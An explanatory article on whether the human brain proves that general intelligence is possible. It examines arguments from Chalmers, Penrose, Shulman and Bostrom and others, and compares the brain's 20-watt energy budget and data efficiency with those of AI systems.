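# The human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and as a benchmark for the efficiency of AI

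## What the brain argument claims, and the facts it starts from

Forecasters and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use facts about the human brain as evidence about whether anyone can build a machine that thinks as broadly as a person, what it would cost, and whether its abilities would stop at the human level. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and with it a person can learn chess, chemistry or a second language. A growing child also encounters far less text than developers use to train the language models behind today's chatbots. The core of this reasoning is usually called an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an actual instance of it.

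Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, made the argument in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the mind as his reference point because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. As support, he notes that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build jets and computers.

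In that passage, Hassabis treats the brain both as evidence that general intelligence can exist and as the standard for judging a machine. He thinks nobody will be sure they have built a fully general system until it can do everything the brain is known to do. One test he suggests is to limit a system to knowledge from 1910 or earlier and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He expects foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots, to form the backbone of any AGI. He considers it an open empirical question whether making them bigger will be enough, and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed.

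### Three conclusions

Hassabis's remark depends only on the most modest conclusion people draw from the brain, that general intelligence is physically possible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the same conclusion when he accepted an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto in June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). The Decoder reported that he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer should not do the same things. Unlike the existence proof alone, his argument assumes that what the brain does is computation that a digital machine could also carry out.

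A more ambitious conclusion drawn from the brain is that AI could need far less energy and data than it does now, because a brain needs so little of either. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less energy than modern AI systems, and they look for biological principles that could guide AI design. Flapping Airplanes, a research company in San Francisco, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

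Investors have put money behind this idea. Flapping Airplanes, which works on training models with less data and less computing power, raised $1 billion in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The deal valued the company at $6 billion, four times its January value, though it had no product on sale. Stanciuc also mentions Flourish, a start-up trying to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Learning from less data and using less energy are separate aims, since a system could learn from very little text and still use a lot of electricity.

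The last conclusion is that systems better than the brain are possible. The distance between the brain and the best possible system is called the headroom, a term that means little without a specific measure, such as energy, speed, size or data needs. People who expect headroom reason that the brain is one design, which evolution arrived at under its own constraints, and that its existence is no evidence that it is the best. The argument concerns what physics and engineering allow, regardless of whether anyone is close to building such a system. Other claims about AI beyond the human level concern the course of AI development. For example, Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI is already beginning to slip past human-level AGI toward "superintelligence", which the magazine defines as AI smarter than all humans combined.

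### Birds and aircraft

Birds help to distinguish these conclusions. Anyone who has watched a crow knows that a body heavier than air can fly, and people knew this long before they could build one. But that observation leaves nearly every other question open.

The brain's existence doesn't show when general AI will be built. Not Boring's *Airbound* recounts that Leonardo da Vinci studied birds around 1500, four centuries before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Birds flew just as well in Leonardo's time as in the Wrights', so nobody in 1500 could have worked out from them whether aircraft were ten years away or four hundred.

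Birds also don't show people how to build an aircraft. The Wright brothers' machine had fixed wings, an engine and propellers, while birds flap their wings. Watching birds twist their wingtips did help the brothers develop wing warping, a way of controlling an aircraft by twisting its wings. But Orville Wright later said that learning flight from a bird was a good deal like learning magic from a magician, because once you know the trick, you see things you had overlooked.

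Birds also don't set an upper limit on what aircraft can do. In October 1958 a Pan Am Boeing 707 took passengers from New York to Paris, carrying far more than any bird can and flying much faster. Birds are still better in other ways, since no airliner can land on a branch or repair its own wing. A sparrow flies on a few grams of seed a day, which shows how little energy flight can take for something that weighs about thirty grams, but not for something that weighs a hundred tonnes.

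For AGI, the most important point is that the brain argument can't be used to predict a date, because people so often ask for one. The brain was as good an existence proof in 1950 as it is now, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive has to rest on something else, as Hassabis's own forecasts do. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he put its arrival at about 2030, plus or minus a year, and spoke of AI agents that had started to be useful in people's work, but did not mention neurons.

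### The brain in numbers

The human brain holds roughly 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. Riaz describes how they work in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. A neuron receives signals from its neighbours through junctions called synapses. When the combined effect of those signals crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. Synapses differ in how strongly they respond, and the brain uses those strengths both to store information and to process it.

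The neuron count is the most reliable of the basic numbers. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells of four male brains and found 86 billion neurons, give or take about 8 billion. No one has counted the synapses of a whole human brain, so researchers count them in small tissue samples and scale up. Their estimates range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

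Firing rates are even less certain. A busy neuron can fire more than a hundred times per second, but the average over all neurons is low, with estimates ranging from about 0.1 to a few spikes per second. One reason for the uncertainty is that electrodes more easily detect cells that fire a lot, so quiet cells are often missing from the data.

The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. People differ by a few watts, but this hardly matters next to the tenfold uncertainty about synapses. That is one reason comparisons use the 20-watt figure much more often than firing rates.

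### The units of AI

Computer scientists measure an AI system's computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A high-end AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith's much-quoted central estimate for the brain is the same, though his range is very wide.

A parameter is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. Writers often compare parameters with synapses, since both determine how strongly one unit affects another, but the two are not equivalent. Large language models have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Models with very different parameter counts can sometimes perform the same task about equally well. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) describes Ben Cowley and colleagues'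 model of one part of the visual system, built from data on macaque monkeys. The team cut the model from 60 million variables to 10,000 by removing redundant parts and applying statistical techniques like those that compress digital photos, and it performed nearly as well.

Language models read text in tokens, pieces that are on average shorter than an English word. A thousand words of ordinary English come to about 1,300 tokens.

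Training a model and running it are separate activities with very different costs. During training, a program adjusts the parameters over and over so that the model does better on its training material. When people later use the model, the parameters normally stay as they are. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, running takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much as the prediction itself. In symbols:

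training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand-token exchange with the finished model would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training computation would be enough for 30 billion such exchanges. A brain has no such division between training and use, because a person keeps learning while working.

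Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, roughly estimates that a person takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour on average. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, so the estimate from Flapping Airplanes is similar.

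These ratios compare totals, however, so they measure sample efficiency only where the two learners end up equally good at the same thing. A model trained on trillions of tokens has been trained on far more subjects than any one person has studied. Repetition also complicates the count. Dwarkesh points out that a student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times.

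### Power, energy, computation and data

Comparisons between brains and machines involve four quantities that people often confuse. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period or for a task, measured in joules, and a one-watt device uses one joule per second. Computation is the number of operations performed, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is the amount of material the learner takes in, measured in words or bits.

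The brain's power use of 20 watts does not settle how much energy a thought takes. In an hour the brain uses 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 joules, but it would have used most of that at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. By that estimate, an hour of hard thinking takes about 3,600 joules if we count only the increase over rest, or 72,000 if we also count the energy that keeps the brain running.

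Comparisons between brains and AI can also confuse power with energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) begins with the observation that large training runs consume megawatt-hours of electricity while the brain needs only about 20 watts. A megawatt-hour is an amount of energy and a watt is a rate of energy use, so the two figures can't be compared directly. At a steady 20 watts, a brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years. The largest training runs use far more than that.

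Takahashi and Hayashi also argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if the people making them state the boundary, or which energy flows they include. For a person, the boundary could include only the brain or the whole body. For an AI system, it could include only the chips or also the building's cooling, and it may or may not include the energy used for training.

Computation is also distinct from energy use. The same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP take more energy on an old chip than on a new one, so a developer can use less energy without reducing the number of operations. The brain's computation cannot be counted directly in FLOP, because neurons do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Any FLOP figure for the brain is an estimate of how much computation a computer would need to match it at some task.

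In the training formula, halving the number of tokens halves the FLOP if the model's size is fixed. But a learner that needs fewer words may do much more computation on each one, in which case it uses no less computation overall. The comparison also depends on the unit of data. A count of words covers only language, while a count of bits would include the great deal that a child takes in through the eyes and hands, even before hearing many words.

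## Does the brain prove that artificial general intelligence is possible?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the brain argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His main subject was whether intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, but he first gave two reasons to expect human-level machines, one based on copying the brain and the other on how the brain came to exist.

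Chalmers uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. This definition assumes that the intelligence of people and machines can be measured on a common scale. He accepts that assumption for simplicity, and later shows that he can reason about specific abilities, such as programming, instead. In his conclusions, "before long" means within centuries, and "absent defeaters" means unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from building what they are able to build.

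### Copying the brain

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. Within centuries, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulated brain would count as AI.

By a machine he means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, which is how biologists think of the heart or the kidney. The definition doesn't imply that the brain works like a computer. Neuroscience supports this premise better than the other two. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 that the flow of sodium and potassium ions through a nerve cell's membrane accounts for its spikes, and they wrote equations that predict a spike's shape. Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol change how people think by changing the brain's tissue or chemistry. No experiment has found anything other than ordinary physics and chemistry making a neuron fire.

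Chalmers concedes that human-level AI might be impossible if a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does and nobody can copy that mind. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but sees little evidence that a nonphysical mind affects the brain.

The premise about emulation includes a claim about physics, that a simulation can follow any physical process, including those in a brain, as closely as one likes. It also includes a forecast that people will acquire the scans, models and computers to emulate a brain. Neuroscientists have made progress but are still far from this. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each cell responds to its inputs and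 how its synapses change with experience. Chalmers himself had the impression that most neuroscientists found the popular timetables for brain emulation too optimistic.

Whether an emulated brain would count as AI depends on definitions. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Under these definitions, the premise that an emulated brain would be AI is almost true by stipulation, because a system that acts as a person would in every kind of situation is as intelligent as a person.

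That stipulation keeps consciousness out of the argument. John Searle argued in 1980 that someone who knows no Chinese could produce sensible replies in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but his argument here doesn't depend on that. A machine that could do original chemistry would change the world just as much if it understood and felt nothing. Someone who doubts that an emulated brain would have an inner life can therefore still accept Chalmers's argument about intelligence.

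### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce AI within centuries. He reasons that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. He assumes that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes divine help and extraordinary luck.

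Biology strongly supports the claim that human intelligence evolved, although biologists can't yet say how much luck that took. The claim about what people can do is a judgement about engineers, and neuroscience has little bearing on it. Engineers have overtaken evolution in some areas, as aircraft show, but no laboratory has produced living cells from simple molecules, as evolution (or the chemistry that preceded it) did. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a reasonable initial case.

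He also didn't base his timeline on the brain. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than 50%. He was cautious because one AI method after another had raised hopes and then disappointed. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he didn't trust forecasts that extrapolated hardware speed.

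### What "possible" can mean

People who say that the brain proves AGI is possible may mean several different things, and the brain supports some of them much better than others.

| What "AGI is possible" might mean | What the brain contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Some physical system can have general intelligence | An actual example | Thinking is a physical process |
| A digital computer can have it | No direct evidence, since the brain is not a digital computer | A computer can reproduce whatever makes the brain's behaviour intelligent |
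| Human engineers can build it | Evidence that a process without foresight succeeded at least once | People can find a design and afford the materials, data and energy |
| Present methods can produce it | No direct evidence, since nobody trains a child the way developers train a language model | Today's methods have no gap that more data and computing power would leave open |
| Someone will build it by a given date | No evidence | A forecast about research and investment is right |

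Strictly speaking, the brain proves only the claim in the first row, which doesn't require the system to be artificial. Parents produce generally intelligent physical systems without knowing how they work, and Chalmers remarks that biological reproduction is currently the standard way of creating human-level intelligence. Few people who believe that the mind is physical would dispute the first row, so most of the disagreement is about whether a computer could be generally intelligent and whether engineers could build one that is.

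Flapping Airplanes, the company working on models that need less data, uses the brain to support a narrower claim. One of its co-founders told TechCrunch in February 2026 that the brain is an existence proof that there are other algorithms, meaning other than those behind today's language models. This is easier to defend than a claim about AGI, because it requires only that the brain learns differently from these models. Neuroscientists have good reasons to think it does. Developers train language models by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Nobody has found the brain doing this the way computers do.

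The co-founder's claim doesn't show that anyone can identify the brain's algorithm, or that the algorithm is the reason people need so little data, since a newborn's brain already carries the results of evolution. It also doesn't imply that AI would be cheaper. In TBPN's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), co-founder Aidan Smith suspected that data-efficient models might cost no less to run and could even be larger than current ones, citing the human brain as support.

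A much bolder claim appears in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which excerpts a Wired article about a project to build an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less. The article calls the human brain the proof of concept. The brain proves that 20 watts are enough for a thinking device made of living cells, but whether 50 watts could be enough for an artificial one depends on what engineers can build it from.

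### Could a computer do what the brain does?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that human thought includes something no computer program can reproduce. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas had in 1961, that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true and so must be doing more than following those rules. A common reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people have no guarantee that their own reasoning is consistent.

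Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, let the brain do what a computer can't. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these quantum states would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues estimated that the states could last up to about 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than the firing time. Most neuroscientists remain unconvinced that such states have anything to do with thinking.

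Chalmers's reply holds even if Penrose is right. Penrose agrees that the brain is a mechanical system but thinks it relies on unusual physics, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. That device would be artificial, though not a digital computer. Chalmers answers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but Chalmers points out that this does not rule out artificial systems that work in some other way. Neural networks, including today's language models, are one example.

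Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, but in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) they hold that AGI is impossible. They first set out the argument they oppose. The brain is a physical system, physical laws govern how it changes, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. (The physicist David Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary computer can't meet his strict standard for simulating quantum systems.) Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that this principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.

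Their more important objection is that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, they say, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They claim that nobody can get this information, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had it.

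This sets a much higher standard than Chalmers does, since he asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. A cup of coffee or a night's sleep changes the state of a brain's particles, yet the person stays intelligent, so general intelligence can't depend on the exact state of each particle. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. Landgrebe and Smith have identified a weakness in the forecast that people will be able to emulate a brain, because neuroscientists lack good models of the whole brain even at much coarser levels.

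Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine can't learn general intelligence from data, because human behaviour and the world around it are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time matches the average over all cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all outcomes grows by 5% a round, but almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. In a non-ergodic world, they say, the future doesn't resemble a sample from the past, so a model that does well on its training data isn't guaranteed to do well later.

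But people live in the same world, and their brains also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these brains are physical, so non-ergodicity alone can't prevent a physical system from coping with new situations. Their conclusion must therefore rest on a limit to what engineers can model or discover. Evolution produced the brain without using a model of anything, which is some evidence against such a limit.

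### Does energy rule it out?

The usual reason for thinking that a computer could be intelligent is substrate independence, the idea that thinking depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. The philosopher Paul Thagard disputed this idea in 2022. He argued that real information processing takes energy and that the amount depends on the material, so thinking is not independent of the material.

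Thagard is right that the material matters in practice. But two systems can do the same things while using different amounts of energy. An old laptop and a new phone can run the same program and give the same answers, although one drains its battery faster. Energy could still prevent human engineers from building AGI, but only if AGI needed more than they could ever supply.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, tried to estimate how much more energy-efficient the brain is than a computer. They started with a very detailed biological simulation of brain tissue from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. A supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. Scaling this up ten thousandfold to the 10¹¹ neurons they assume for a human brain gave them 2.7 gigawatts,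 or about 7.8 × 10¹³ joules to simulate one second of brain activity. Because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, they multiplied the efficiency gap by 30,000. They put the brain's power use at 12 watts and concluded that it is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer.

They then estimated the power that an artificial superintelligence would need:

power = brain's power × efficiency gap × number of people to match × margin of superiority

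They set the margin at three because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. A machine that outdid one person by this margin would need 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3, or about 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo all 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output.

Their efficiency figure contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 7.8 × 10¹³ joules by the 12 joules a brain uses per second gives 6.5 × 10¹², about a quarter of the ratio they report. The correction barely affects their conclusion, because a machine that had to outdo one person would still need about 200 times the capacity of the United States.

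Their assumption about how much computation intelligence requires matters far more. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine wouldn't have to copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation, and they take that amount from a simulation of the brain's biophysics. They accept that leaving out precise biological detail could reduce the amount, perhaps a thousandfold. The reduction could be much larger. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers takes an enormous number of operations, while adding the numbers directly takes one. Similarly, some of what happens in a neuron keeps the cell alive, and nobody knows how much of the rest a machine would have to reproduce.

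The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation of a whole human brain would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s to run in real time. That is some 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which one high-end chip can reach on roughly a kilowatt. Carlsmith's figure may be far too low, and no experiment has confirmed it. But without a reason to prefer the detailed simulation, Stiefel and Coggan's calculation gives the computing power needed for only one very demanding way to build an intelligent machine, and other ways may need less.

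Their objection applies to present-day semiconductor chips. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that a machine built from large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), do not dispute the idea that thinking is computation, which they call a useful tool for cognitive science. But they deny that engineers can get a human-like system by training it on examples of human behaviour, and they offer a mathematical proof. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem states that, without further assumptions about the class of models, learning even an approximate model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems.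 In the worst case, the time that known methods need grows so quickly with the size of the problem that they soon become useless.

The proof concerns an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

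Here s is a situation and A(s) is what the program does in it. B(s) is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is therefore the success rate of a blind guess. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. The program has to do only slightly better than guessing, and the engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

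Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineer's modest task is intractable because a fast method for it would also quickly solve a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard. In that problem, someone receives a source of examples and has to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or whether no short program does noticeably better than chance.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the engineer's task as learning the distribution of human behaviour, but their formal proof allows any distribution from which a computer can draw samples efficiently. This includes artificial distributions designed to be unlearnable, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its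 input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess players, for example, follow the rules of the game, which exclude most sequences of moves. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether one could learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would imply that some tasks computers can already do are intractable. Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, would leave the mathematics unchanged, so learning to classify those photographs would be intractable too. Yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

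The networks succeeded with ImageNet partly because of their inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same features in every part of an image. Guerzhoy thinks that a valid proof against AGI would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no available bias makes it learnable. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable. Children show that a physical system with suitable biases can learn to think like a person from limited experience, but Guerzhoy notes that nobody knows whether engineers will find the right biases for AGI.

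### What if evolution was very lucky?

Chalmers's evolutionary argument assumes that human intelligence didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't support this assumption. Whether intelligence as advanced as ours evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, the inhabitants of any planet where it does evolve will find that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because only places where intelligence evolved have anyone there to observe it.

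One brain is enough to show that general intelligence is physically possible, however unlikely it was to evolve, so the effect doesn't change that conclusion. But it does affect how difficult we should expect the engineering to be. If workable designs are so rare that evolution found one by a freak accident, engineers might search for a very long time.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom work through two leading approaches. Under one of them, the self-indication assumption, people should take their own existence as evidence for theories in which many observers exist. Someone who starts out thinking that easy and nearly impossible evolution are equally likely would then conclude that easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological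 evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. Their own existence is then not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every such observer evolved somewhere. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence, provided that observers didn't need them to exist. The best examples are abilities that evolved separately in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory and tool use independently. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

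So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could itself have been lucky. They add that the brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that evolution couldn't have extended to human-level thinking, and that no species other than humans has reached that level.

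The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Suppose a burglar must pick several locks within an hour, some of which would normally take days. If we hear only about burglars who succeeded, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, and about that much time will usually be left at the end. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion. In a model like this, that leftover time suggests that human evolution involved fewer than about eight extremely unlikely steps, and probably no more than one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. The physicist Brandon Carter, who developed this approach, also used timing to argue that intelligence probably isn't very easy to evolve.

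Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without defeating it. They see the computing power required as a bigger obstacle to producing AGI by rerunning evolution on computers. They start with a deliberately high estimate of 10²⁴ neurons in the world's insects and multiply it by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³⁷ FLOP/s with a very simple neuron model. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s depending on the model's detail, while the fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

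Engineers could use far less computation than evolution did by selecting directly for intelligence, since much of evolution's selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Without such an estimate, the case for AGI has to rest on the hope that engineers will find a much more efficient way to produce intelligence than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for that hope has to come from outside the evolutionary argument.

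## What the brain spends its 20 watts on

The whole brain uses 20 watts, but only part of that power goes to what an engineer would recognise as computing. People who expect AI to become far more efficient usually start from the 20-watt figure.

### How researchers measure it

Neurons run on sugar, so researchers work out the brain's power from what the blood delivers. Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt developed the first reliable way of doing this in people in the 1940s. Their volunteers breathed a little nitrous oxide, and the speed at which the gas built up in blood leaving the head showed how much blood was flowing through the brain. Kety and Schmidt then compared the oxygen in blood from an artery with the oxygen in blood from the jugular vein:

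oxygen used = blood flow × (oxygen in arterial blood − oxygen in venous blood)

The brains of healthy young men used about 3.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute per 100 grams, or 46 millilitres for a brain of 1.4 kilograms. Burning glucose, the brain's main fuel, releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen. A brain of that size therefore uses about 970 joules a minute, or 16 watts.

The same calculation works with glucose. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a typical uptake of 77 milligrams a minute in young adults, which contains enough energy for 20 watts. This figure is higher partly because the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up, but releases some as lactate and turns some into building material for cells. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 17 watts, so the familiar 20 is a round number at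 the upper end of the estimates.

Researchers use positron emission tomography (PET) to see where in the brain the fuel goes. They inject a radioactive substance so similar to glucose that cells take it up. The cells can't finish breaking it down, so it stays inside them, where a scanner detects it.

All these methods count the energy used by every living cell in the brain, including the glia, which support and supply the neurons. They leave out the energy used by the heart, which pumps the blood, and the liver, which helps supply it with sugar.

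### Levy and Calvert's audit

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, tried to separate the energy the brain uses for computing from everything else. Such an estimate starts with how much of the energy in glucose cells can use. Cells break down glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that powers most of their machinery. One molecule of glucose yields about 30 to 32 molecules of ATP, and the rest of its energy becomes heat. At the standard textbook value for the energy of ATP, 20 watts of glucose provide about 7 watts of ATP, or about 11 watts at the higher values that biochemists estimate for living cells.

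People depend on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, for language and planning. Lennie estimated that the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex, uses 44% of the brain's glucose. That would give the neocortex roughly 3 to 5 watts of ATP.

Levy and Calvert then divided the cortex's energy use by purpose. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, an earlier version of their paper, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The total of 3.6 watts fits the rough range above.

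Levy and Calvert's tiny figure for computation depends on defining computation as the step in which a neuron adds up the small currents from its synapses until it fires. They count two later steps as communication: the spike travelling down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, and the release of the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. Sending a result takes a lot of energy partly because there is so much axon. Lennie estimated that the average human cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex alone, ten times the total length of the branches that receive its inputs.

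It would also be reasonable to count communication as part of computation. Engineers include the energy spent moving numbers between memory and processor when they measure a computer's power, and by that standard the cortex's figure would be 3.6 watts. Levy and Calvert also revised their estimate. Their earlier paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much.

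To test their definition, Levy and Calvert assumed that evolution favoured neurons that get the most information out of each joule. A neuron that combines more inputs before firing sends a more informative spike, but each extra input adds less information than the one before and still uses energy. Sending a spike takes a lot of energy however few inputs went into it, so the most efficient neuron collects many first. They calculated an optimum of about 2,000 successful inputs per spike, close to the 2,500 they derived from anatomical and physiological data. The agreement gives their definition some support, though other definitions might also fit. Even by this measure, they found neurons about 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical ideal.

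### What a spike costs

Earlier budgets divided the energy among processes in the cell. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the best known one in 2001. It covered the grey matter of rodents, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. When a neuron receives a signal or fires, sodium ions flow into it, and a pump in the membrane uses one molecule of ATP for every three ions it removes. Attwell and Laughlin therefore estimated the energy from the number of ions. Assuming that each neuron fired four times a second, they attributed 47% of the signalling energy to firing and 34% to the currents that signals cause in the cells receiving them.

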